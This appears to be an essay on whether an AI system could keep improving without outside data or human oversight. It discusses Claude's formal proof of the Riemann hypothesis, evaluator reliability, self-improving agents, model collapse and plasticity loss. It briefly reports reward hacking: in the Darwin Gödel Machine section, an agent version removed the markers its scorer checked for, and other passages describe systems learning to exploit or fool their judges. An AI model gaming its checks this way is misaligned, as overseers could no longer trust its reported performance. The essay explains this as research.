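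Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so a version of Claude helped to check Claude's proof. The check wasn't circular, because the kernels produced the results and dozens of other people got the same ones when they compiled the code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another, and that Lean's literal checking works nothing like a statistical language model.

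The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws heavily on existing human mathematics. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) traces its main estimate to theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa-type bounds, all established tools of number theory. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the Lean code, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a Chinese report on attempts to shorten the code. The rest builds the tools, and much of it is well-known theory that nobody had yet written in Lean. Claude also contributed a great deal itself. In the announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he steered the work to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced" him.

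The loop was also not closed, because Alpöge's timeline, which runs from October 6 to November 16, starts with somebody else's result. On October 6, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since unpacked that proof. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that it contains many ideas people had toyed with but never put together. On a first look, he thought the November proof was completely different.

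An earlier attempt was a little closer to the conditions in Schaul's box. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it drew on earlier human research to raise the proven lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By November, Claude also had OpenAI's result to learn from and the help of a mathematician who knew the problem well. Nobody has worked out how much each of these contributed. The earlier failure is only weak evidence that a closed system couldn't have succeeded, because it was a single attempt.

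A system that can recognise a finished proof may still be a poor judge of how far it is from one. The checker gave little warning that success was near, and the observer in Schaul's example would have seen "no" every day until the last. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. thezvi recounts that when someone asked Claude for the odds of a proof within a 40-day window, it gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

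The proof also shows how a flawless evaluator can miss part of what people want. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* includes remarks to Quanta by Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, who objected that mathematics aims to answer "why?" and that this proof doesn't. Alpöge conceded that much of the code was unnecessary. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on November 25, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines and also published a longer version that is easier to read. Lean accepts both the old and new versions, so people had to decide that a shorter one was worth having.

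Brevity has practical value even for a machine that has no human readers and might not care about elegance. ITHome reports that the original takes 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the short version takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer.

### From proof checkers to self-assessment

Few subjects have anything like Lean. In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues rank the available evaluators from the most reliable to the least:

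| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof checker | Certifies only the statement it receives |
| Execution feedback | A test suite or benchmark | Wrong programs can pass the tests |
| Learned judge | A model that grades answers | The system learns to exploit the judge's mistakes |
| Intrinsic signal | A model's confidence in its own answer | Rewards confident mistakes |

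The evaluators that work on the widest range of tasks are the least reliable. A model can report its confidence about anything, including a poem or a foreign policy, but no proof checker exists for either.

Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement was strongest where the checking was strongest across the papers they surveyed. The Mirror Loop study, which they cite, tested self-improvement without any outside check by having models from three companies criticise and revise their own work for ten rounds. The amount of change from one round to the next fell by 55%, and the models were mostly rewording what they already had. When the researchers added a single verification step in the third round, the amount of change rose again.

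Learned judges fail in the same way the medical critic did once a system has trained against them long enough. If the system and its judge share the same weights, they also tend to make the same mistakes, so training reinforces the errors the model is most confident in.

Chen and colleagues call their finding a pattern and "not a measured law". That caution is justified because a strong checker makes improvement easier to demonstrate as well as easier to achieve. If a model's taste in poetry improved greatly, the improvement would be hard to prove. Some of the pattern would therefore appear even if models improved equally in every field.

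A reliable evaluator is not enough either. The survey describes experiments in which a model trained on programming problems, with rewards from tests that graded its answers accurately. Its success rate still rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, because the training process itself failed.

It is also unclear how far success in the fields at the top of the ranking carries over to those further down. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. How much this matters for a superintelligence on its own depends on how much of what it needs to know resembles mathematics. Deciding what to do with the next century doesn't resemble it, though designing a chip partly does, since a simulator can test the design.

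### Three systems that improve software

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Such proofs would put self-improvement at the top of the ranking, but practical systems cannot produce useful ones. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proofs with tests, which are one step lower in the ranking.

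The system starts with one coding agent, a language model together with the tools and instructions that let it edit software. The agent proposes a change to its own code, and the modified version then attempts a set of programming problems. Versions that still work go into an archive. The system can pick any archived version as the next parent, so a mediocre version can still lead to a good one, but it favors versions that score well and have few descendants. After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark, Polyglot.

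The language model inside the agent never changed, so all the gain came from better tools and working methods. The benchmark and the rule for choosing parents didn't change either. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how rarely they pretended to have used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the scoring program checked for.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, improves other programs rather than itself. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. Language models suggest edits, the system runs and scores each result, and the better programs become the starting point for more edits. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8.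 Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have got any one of these results after a few months' work, so the advance was mainly in speed and breadth.

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. Novikov and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that the system made one important step in training the company's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training as a whole by 1%. AI did speed up the production of AI here, but the overall gain was small because the optimisation left most of the training process unchanged.

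Chen and colleagues report that A-Evolve-Training, the system that ran a language model's post-training for several weeks without human help, detected that its own score no longer matched the model's outside performance and corrected the mismatch. The other two systems didn't do this. A-Evolve-Training could detect the mismatch only because it had outside results to compare with its score, so the finding is consistent with Schaul's view that a closed system can't repair its own feedback. An agent in Schaul's closed system has no outside results, so it can't tell whether its score is rising because it is improving or because it has learned to fool its critic.

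So an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect if it can occasionally be checked against something better. Nobody has established how often these checks are needed.

### Choosing what to work on

All of these systems took their goal from people. A system can check its results honestly, learn from them efficiently, and still spend its time on a question that isn't worth answering. Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in" and think it is the hardest failure to detect from inside, because the scores are genuine and still going up, so the usual warning signs are absent.

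The problem has two parts. The first is judging a proposal that somebody has already made, which resembles checking and can be measured. On SoundnessBench, a test built from 1,099 research proposals rated by human reviewers, twelve leading models consistently overrated the proposals. The second part is coming up with questions and noticing when an old one no longer matters. No evaluator in the ranking helps with this, because each must be given the question before it can mark the answer.

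Until recently, the common view was that AI could carry out research but lacked the judgement to direct it. Anthropic took this position in an essay that the survey discusses. In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted, but people still chose which problems to work on.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tested part of that judgement by giving models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. They also recruited 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task.

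Jaffe and Sherburn also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, the best model that December was about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts, and models were still behind in May. So the common view may well have been right when people formed it.

It is no longer right about choosing experiments, because a model given a research task can now decide what to try next better than the experts in this study could. This is a considerable advantage for a system working alone, which can learn more from each experiment. It is also relevant to Schaul's condition about experience, since choosing good experiments is a way to find the informative parts of a space too large to search in full.

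But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the eight tasks, so their study provides little evidence about whether a model would have picked worthwhile ones. Choosing a task isn't sharply separate from choosing an experiment, because large questions break down into smaller ones, and a model that is good at picking experiments is already picking small questions. Perhaps the same skill extends to much larger questions. To find out, researchers would have to let models set their own agendas and then wait, possibly for years, to see which of their questions were worth asking.

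## Where new information comes from

A system that has chosen a good question can sometimes work out the answer from information it already has, but other answers depend on facts it can get only from the outside world. How long a superintelligence could keep learning in isolation depends on how much it could work out for itself.

### What processing cannot add

Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely illnesses, and a blood test shows only which of two pairs the illness belongs to. Identifying the illness takes two bits of information, because each bit halves the possibilities, and the test supplies one. A program whose only information about the patient is the test result can't determine the second bit, however long it runs, because the result leaves two illnesses equally likely.

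This is an example of the data-processing inequality. Let M be the thing to find out, D the data about it, and Y whatever a program produces from the data. If the program has no other access to M, then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D).

Here I(M; D) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that D reveals about M. In words, processing data can't make it reveal more about its source. A medical textbook might help with the diagnosis, but then the textbook is part of the data. For this reason, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) includes background knowledge on the right-hand side.

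A similar limit applies to a closed program's own states. The argument against fixed systems in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* measured information by the length of the shortest program that prints a string. The usual name for this length is Kolmogorov complexity, or K. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the rule for what happens to it when a function f turns x into f(x):

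K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on x. Now let x be a number t, and let f be the instruction "run program p for t steps and print what is in its memory". Writing t in binary takes about log₂ t digits, so

K(state after t steps) ≤ K(p) + log₂ t + a small remainder.

(The earlier argument allowed 2 log₂ n because the program also has to tell where the number ends. More efficient codes do this with about ten extra bits for numbers of the size used here.)

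A computer taking a billion steps a second would need about 32 years for 10^18 steps. Since log₂ 10^18 is 59.8, its memory would then contain only about 60 bits more information than the program it started with, which is less than eight characters of ordinary text. Running it a thousand times longer would add another ten bits. K(p) covers everything in the machine at the start, so a program that begins with a copy of the internet has a great deal of information but gains almost none by running.

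### What computation can still bring out

AlphaZero used self-play to learn megabytes of weights from little more than the rules of a game, so those 60 bits don't measure skill. Finzi and colleagues trace the mismatch to both limits' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power and so already knows everything the rules imply.

Real observers have to work out what their data implies. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a file that contains a single 1 among zeros. A file of 1,024 digits holds the 10 bits needed to locate the 1. A program with time to read only half the file gets 5.5 bits on average, and with more time it gets closer to 10, although the file hasn't changed. The information bound is the most that unlimited computing could extract from the data, and a real system may extract far less.

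Finzi and colleagues propose "epiplexity" as a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. They look for the program that gives the shortest description of the data within the time limit, counting both the program and whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of that program. The rest of the description looks like noise to this observer.

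Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours'. There are only 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to name one. They started from random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted everything and had nothing left to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could find no pattern in the result. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they received more computing power, even though its program is practically the same length as the other two.

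Even reordering old data can help a model learn. Finzi and colleagues trained one model on chess games written as moves followed by the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. The second model had the harder task, because it had to work out the moves that led to the position. It was no better at chess puzzles but clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

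How much a learner can still learn from a fixed source depends on the learner's limits. In another test with rule 54, models with little computing power had to learn shortcuts, such as how recurring patterns move and collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, models could instead run the simple rule step by step, and the measured structure dropped sharply. A superintelligence might therefore run out of things to learn from some simple worlds sooner than people would. Finzi and colleagues think this case is unusual and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in natural data. But for a fixed dataset, the amount of structure given by their formula approaches a ceiling that depends on the dataset's size.

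Zenil and colleagues also kept the evidence fixed. They hid 48 rules for generating binary digits among 11,250 candidates and revealed the first 16 digits of each sequence. A program then searched through longer and longer candidates for rules that fitted those digits, and averaged their predictions for the next 64. It was 75% accurate, compared with 54% for a small neural network and about 50% for guessing. The comparison favors the search, because the right rule was always among its candidates and the network had only those 16 digits to train on. Still, the search's predictions improved without any new evidence. Under the paper's theory, shorter rules should get more weight, but giving them more weight reduced the accuracy to 65%.

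A closed system could learn a great deal in mathematics, programming and games, and could work out many unnoticed consequences of known physics, but it couldn't answer questions its data leave open. If two theories agree on every measurement so far but predict different results for the next one, somebody or something has to take that measurement to decide between them.

### A model that imitates itself

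Generating text and training on it is a much weaker process than searching for consequences. Zenil and colleagues begin with the ideal case, in which a model Q produces unlimited text and a successor R learns to predict it. R's average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

The first term is the unpredictability of Q's text, which R can't change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R's probabilities are from Q's. It is zero only when they are the same, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of Q. Perfect self-imitation therefore neither improves a model nor, contrary to what sceptics often say, makes it worse.

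When a model learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's output, rare words can disappear by chance. Suppose a word makes up 1 in 1,000 of the words a model produces. The chance that it never appears in a sample of 1,000 words is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. If the word is missing and the successor simply copies the frequencies in the sample, neither the successor nor its descendants will ever produce it. Words that are overrepresented in the sample by chance will become more common in the next generation.

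Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the probability that two random draws from the model differ. With samples of size N, each generation keeps, on average, a fraction 1 − 1/N of the previous generation's diversity. At N = 1,000, half the diversity is gone after about 693 generations. If the sample size stays fixed, the model eventually produces the same word forever, and which word it is depends on chance.

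Larger samples slow this down. If the sample starts at 1,000 and doubles every generation, the total loss of diversity is about 0.2%, however long the process runs. But the unusual word still has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation. Losing it barely changes the measure, because two random draws seldom include a rare word. A model could therefore look almost as diverse as before and still have lost rare facts that a system on its own might later need.

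### How little outside data is enough

To model a partly open system, Zenil and colleagues mix some outside data into each round:

Q_{t+1} = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t.

P is the true distribution, Q_t is the model's distribution in round t, and α_t is the share of outside data in that round. Subtracting P from both sides shows that each round multiplies the error, Q_t − P, by 1 − α_t. After n rounds, the error is the initial error multiplied by

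(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_n).

If the share stays at 10%, the error shrinks by a tenth each round and goes to zero. If the share shrinks over time, the error may or may not go to zero. The table compares shares of 1/(t + 1) and 1/(t + 1)², counting rounds from t = 1.

| Round | Outside share, 1/(t + 1) | Error left | Outside share, 1/(t + 1)² | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
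| 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.83% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.0098% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.0001% | 50.05% |

Under the first schedule, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which equals 1/(n + 1) and goes to zero. Under the second, half the initial error remains for ever. A shrinking share of outside data still brings the error to zero if the shares add up to infinity. The first schedule meets this condition because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, but the second doesn't because 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds about 0.645.

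Chen and colleagues, citing an earlier version of Zenil and colleagues' paper, report that a self-training model needs outside signal that never dwindles to nothing. Zenil and colleagues now call that claim too strong.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because the share of outside examples can shrink while their number grows. With finite samples, Zenil and colleagues can guarantee that the error vanishes if the number of outside examples per round also grows without limit. One schedule that works has an outside share of 1/(t + 1) and a total sample of (t + 1)² examples in round t. By round 1,000, the outside share has fallen to about 0.1%, but the sample has grown to about a million, so the system takes in about 1,000 outside examples, compared with two in the first round.

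The model also assumes that the world stays the same. If P changes after round 1,000 of the first schedule, each new round carries so little weight that halving the new error takes about another thousand rounds. A system in a changing world would have to raise the share again whenever something important changed, and it would need outside data to notice the change.

No one has worked out the equivalent for real systems. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the minimum rate of outside signal needed to sustain improvement.

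### Experiments on model collapse

The best-known experiment is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), the model then generated the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset, used it to produce another, and repeated the process.

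Shumailov and colleagues measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no real articles, the reported loss of performance was "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor.

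Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some text that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about churches, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something that had appeared in more than 100 languages.

Shumailov and colleagues called the process inevitable and the damage irreversible, but their proofs assume that each generation's data replace all earlier data, as in the vanishing-word example. They also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so would have favoured ordinary text even without bad luck in sampling. The experiment shows that carelessly training models on their predecessors' output does damage, but a superintelligence would have no obvious reason to throw away its earlier data.

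*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested the alternative of keeping the real data and adding each generation's output to it, and collapse no longer occurred. This is probably because, in the example of the vanishing word, the word stays in the archive once it is there, and each new batch has less influence on the whole. When the nth batch joins n − 1 earlier ones of the same size, chance can move the overall frequencies only 1/n as far as it could in a single batch. The total variance therefore grows in proportion to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. However many generations follow, the expected squared error is at most about 1.65 times that of the original sample.

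This keeps the archive from drifting far, but it doesn't improve on the original sample. If a word was missing from the first thousand words, no amount of accumulated output will supply it. An archive can help prevent collapse, but learning something new requires more than an archive.

Researchers have since moved from asking whether collapse happens to asking under what conditions it happens. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists three factors from earlier work: how good the first model is, how much real data the process keeps, and how the sample size changes. It also reports that biased selection can speed up collapse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes experiments with image generators in which loops that kept enough human data avoided collapse, while fully synthetic ones steadily lost variety. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026)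 describes watermarks that let developers recognise synthetic data and exclude it.

Filtering is more promising for a system on its own, because it can add information as well as protect it. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a filter passes 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. About 82% of the answers that pass are right. If a successor learns to imitate those answers and its own answers go through the same filter, the figure rises to 93%, and after another round to 98%. The figure improves because the filter passes right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and it would stay at 60% if the two rates were equal.

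The filter doesn't have to be perfect. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 result that an imperfect verifier can still lead to the best possible classifier, depending on how often it accepts correct and incorrect labels. But consistent mistakes are dangerous. Suppose 1% of the original answers share one error that the filter always passes. If the filter rejects a tenth of the right answers each round, the error outnumbers them after 39 rounds. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of loops that generate, check and retrain, treats this amplification of a verifier's errors as one of the main ways such loops can fail. It also considers a loop that keeps producing the kinds of answer it accepted first and stops finding new ones.

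Zenil and colleagues compared one closed loop with two open loops, using the same 48 hidden rules as before. Each loop started with eight correct digits and ran for 14 cycles, adding one digit per cycle. The closed loop took each new digit from its best guess at the rule. One open loop received the true digit at a random position, and the other received it at the position where its leading candidate rules disagreed most.

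| Loop | Accuracy on outside test | Rules found exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| True digit at random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| True digit at chosen position | 100% | 100% |

All three loops were perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so the closed loop could not have used its own consistency to detect that it was performing barely better than chance.

It is not surprising that an open loop wins when its supervisor gives it correct answers and the right rule is always among the candidates, but the size of the gap fits the information bound. Picking one rule out of 11,250 takes up to about 13.5 bits. Eight digits can't supply that many, and digits the system generates itself add none. Adding 14 more true digits supplies enough.

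### Programs that rewrite themselves

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) shows that, in one respect, a program that rewrites its own code, including the part that does the rewriting, is still bound by the limits on fixed programs.

Lu considers problems with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a number is prime. Some are impossible for any ordinary program to solve, however much time and memory it has. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for every program. The problems that a computer can solve with a particular outside resource, such as a database, form a class.

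Lu's theorem concerns an agent that can change its solver, its evaluator and its method of improvement any number of times, provided every change is computable. The whole process can solve only problems that were already in the agent's starting class. As with the information bound, this is because a program and all its computable rewrites amount to one fixed program. If the agent could solve the halting problem, so could that fixed program, which Turing proved impossible.

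The theorem rules out almost nothing that people mean by improvement, because the class sets no limit on time or memory. Perfect play at Go is already in the class of an ordinary 1950s computer, which could in principle try every game. Lu gives the example of an agent that keeps adding answers to a table. The number of questions it can answer quickly keeps growing forever, but the agent never leaves its class. An intelligence explosion would only require a machine to get much better at problems that computers can solve, not to solve the halting problem.

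The theorem also gives no advantage to systems that have people around them. Any finite collection of human books would fit inside a program, so by Lu's reasoning such a collection can't lift an agent into a higher class. Lu says explicitly that the halting problem doesn't make human input necessary. People would be necessary only if they were the sole source of some information the task required. Chen and colleagues base their distinction between recursive and unbounded self-improvement on an earlier version of Lu's work. The distinction is sound for classes of problems, but it gives no reason to expect progress in skill to stop soon, or at all.

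*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies the same branch of mathematics to the evaluator. It argues that no procedure that always finishes can correctly decide whether every proposed change is an improvement, and that searching for good changes instead doesn't help if the proposals can adapt to the evaluator. This limit doesn't apply if the system considers a finite set of proposals and judges each by what it does within a fixed time. Engineers already work this way, but they don't know what a change will do after the test ends.

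### Without people, or cut off from the world

Lu also asks when a learner can safely dismiss its teacher, which is close to the question of when an AI could do without people. Even a small case shows the difficulty. Suppose a lamp has three switches, and the learner knows that the lamp lights when an odd number of certain switches are on, but not which switches count. The ones that count are switches 1 and 2. The learner turns on 1 and 2, and the lamp stays dark. It tries 1 and 3, then 2 and 3, and the lamp lights both times. The learner could now believe that only switch 3 matters, because that rule fits all three results. Turning on switch 1 alone would show the mistake, because the lamp would light.

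The learner gained no information from the third test, because the first two results already implied its outcome. Lu proves that a learner that knows the general form of the rule can recognise such wasted tests, and so can tell when it has asked enough. Without that knowledge, it may stop too soon. In one set of 600 simulated tasks, Lu dismissed the teacher once the learner's predictions stopped changing. In 193 of them, the learner's error rate was still above the 2% target. A superintelligence could make the same mistake if it concluded from its settled opinions that it had nothing more to learn from people.

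A superintelligence could stop learning from people and still learn from the world. Zenil and colleagues distinguish autonomy, which means working without people, from what they call epistemic closure. A system is epistemically closed when its evidence, training targets and evaluators all come from the same family of models, with nothing independent to show that they are wrong. A superintelligence that kept running experiments after people had died out would be autonomous but not closed. Its measurements would be an external signal in the sense the inequality requires, because they would depend on the world and not just on what the system already believes.

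Human data don't necessarily give a system new information. A million more web pages that repeat what a model already knows add almost nothing, however many people wrote them, and one failed experiment can add more. If the system thinks two outcomes are equally likely, seeing which one happens gives it one bit of information. If it is 99% sure of the outcome and its confidence is justified, it gains about 0.08 of a bit on average. Singling out one theory among a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits, which means 20 ideal yes-or-no experiments or roughly 250 whose outcomes are 99% predictable.

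A more intelligent system could therefore learn more from each experiment. In the test with hidden rules, the loop that chose its own questions needed about 5 cycles on average to find the rule, compared with about 7 for the loop that received random digits. Zenil and colleagues consider this a plausible form of positive feedback, in which a better model produces better questions and the answers improve the model. This is a more credible route to sustained learning than training a model on its own text. It requires working instruments but no human, and faster thinking can't always shorten the time experiments take.

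A system can also become less open to new information while its instruments keep running. It chooses what to measure and how to interpret the results, and it might stop running experiments that could contradict its favourite theory. Asking another AI for a second opinion helps only if the two make different mistakes. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of open language models on simple number sequences and compared how each departed from a set of reference predictors. The departures had a correlation of 0.47 between models of the same family and 0.29 between models of different families. They call this finding exploratory because they chose the test after seeing an earlier result. If it holds up, even AIs from different developers would provide less independent checking than one would expect from their number.

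The paper's subtitle claims that the singularity is "not near without symbolic model synthesis". The paper applies this term to any system that builds explicit hypotheses or programs and tests them against something independent, so a neural network can qualify. It also says that the Fable and Astra models already incorporate symbolic model synthesis and are no longer purely statistical. The argument therefore rules out a superintelligence that learns only by imitating itself, which few people propose to build, but not one that can test its hypotheses in its own laboratory.

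## Whether a system can go on absorbing what it learns

A superintelligence with its own laboratory would never run out of new measurements, but it could still stop learning from them. To keep adding to what it knows, it would have to absorb new information without losing too much of what it had already learned, and neural networks have trouble with both.

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. The same weights serve every task. For example, a network might have a single weight, w, that multiplies its input. Learning to double numbers sets w to 2. If the network then trains on multiplying numbers by five, w moves to 5 and the network can no longer double them. A bigger network has room for both skills, but training on the second alone does nothing to preserve the first. Researchers call this loss of earlier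 abilities catastrophic forgetting, and they have known about it since the 1980s.

A network can also lose plasticity, its remaining ability to learn new things. One common kind of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training pushes that total below zero for every example, the unit always outputs zero. The training algorithm adjusts each weight according to how a small change to it would affect the error. For this unit, small changes have no effect, so the algorithm leaves its weights as they are. A network with many such units may keep its old skills but has fewer units left to learn with.

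Freezing a network's weights easily prevents it from forgetting, but also stops it from learning. A network that adjusts quickly to each new example keeps learning, but soon overwrites what it learned from earlier ones.

### Two thousand small tasks

The best-known demonstration of lost plasticity is by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They took 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a network to tell two of them apart, such as cats and houses. Then they trained it on another two, and so on for 2,000 pairs. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times, and then they tested it on 200 new ones. The pairs didn't get harder, so a fall in accuracy would mean the network had become worse at learning.

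The network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, it did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixels. An earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% to 77%. Guessing would score 50%.

A system can lose its ability to learn even when its task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing every attempt. This can happen because an agent behaves differently as it learns, so it encounters different data even in an unchanging environment.

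Several popular training techniques made the problem worse. Penalising large weights helped, and what helped most was a method the team calls continual backpropagation. It is ordinary training with one addition:

1. The algorithm keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. Every so often it picks the least useful unit and gives it new random incoming weights.
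3. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that at first the newcomer doesn't disturb anything the network already does.
4. It protects the newcomer from replacement until it has had time to become useful.

Continual backpropagation needs to replace very few units. In one experiment it replaced 1 in 100,000 per update, or about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. The experiment started with five classes of image and added five at a time until there were 100. By the end, the ordinary network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes, and continual backpropagation removed the gap.

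Dohare and colleagues say that their method maintains plasticity "indefinitely". This is an extrapolation, since their longest image sequences had 5,000 tasks, but the result refutes the view that neural networks must eventually lose their ability to learn. The experiments provide little evidence about forgetting, because the researchers never retested the networks on earlier pairs of classes, and in the experiment with 100 classes they kept training on the old ones.

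### Does size help?

These networks were tiny, and in 2024 a comparable study of large language models would have cost far too much. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) carried out part of such a study in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. They trained eight GPT-type models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary). They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it.

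At first, practice with other languages made the larger models quicker at Vietnamese. Eventually every model became slower, the small ones first. The turning point fitted a power law,

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token stages before the decline begins. Making a model ten times larger postpones the decline by a factor of 10^0.8269, or about 6.7. The table gives some values, of which only the first lies within the range they tested.

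| Parameters | Tokens before decline | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 314 million | 0.69 trillion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |
| 1 trillion | 540 trillion | 540 |

The last row extrapolates the law to a model more than 3,000 times the size of the largest one in the study, so it is only an illustration. But it shows why both sides can cite this result. A developer who trains a large model once may never reach the decline, while a system that is supposed to learn forever would eventually reach it, and making the model larger would only delay this.

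The law also predicts when learning starts to slow down, not when it stops, and the slowdown in these experiments was small. It also appeared when models trained steadily on a mixture of all eight languages. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting performance after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages took turns. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models and found idle units, growing weights and attention heads that had stopped being selective, but none of these tracked the decline in every model. They did not try continual backpropagation, so their result is about standard training, and I would not read it as a limit on language models in general.

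### How long the gains last in current models

Most language models avoid the problem by not learning after release. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) describes people who spend weeks telling a coding assistant the same preferences, because its weights are frozen and it can remember only what fits in text it can reread. The paper proposes a remedy modeled on sleep, in which the assistant would collect facts in its context during the day and write them into its weights at night.

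Chen and colleagues sort the improvements a system makes during use by how long they last. A corrected answer lasts until the task ends, and temporary changes to the weights last for a session. Changes to the notes, tools and instructions around the model can accumulate for as long as somebody keeps the files.

Notes do help a model solve more tasks, but in one test they didn't make it more dependable. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave a frozen model, Mistral Large, 97 tasks with four attempts at each. Without memory, it solved 13 tasks at least once. With a store of past experience it solved 16, and with stored instructions it solved 32. But it solved only about 3% of the tasks on all four attempts, with or without memory.

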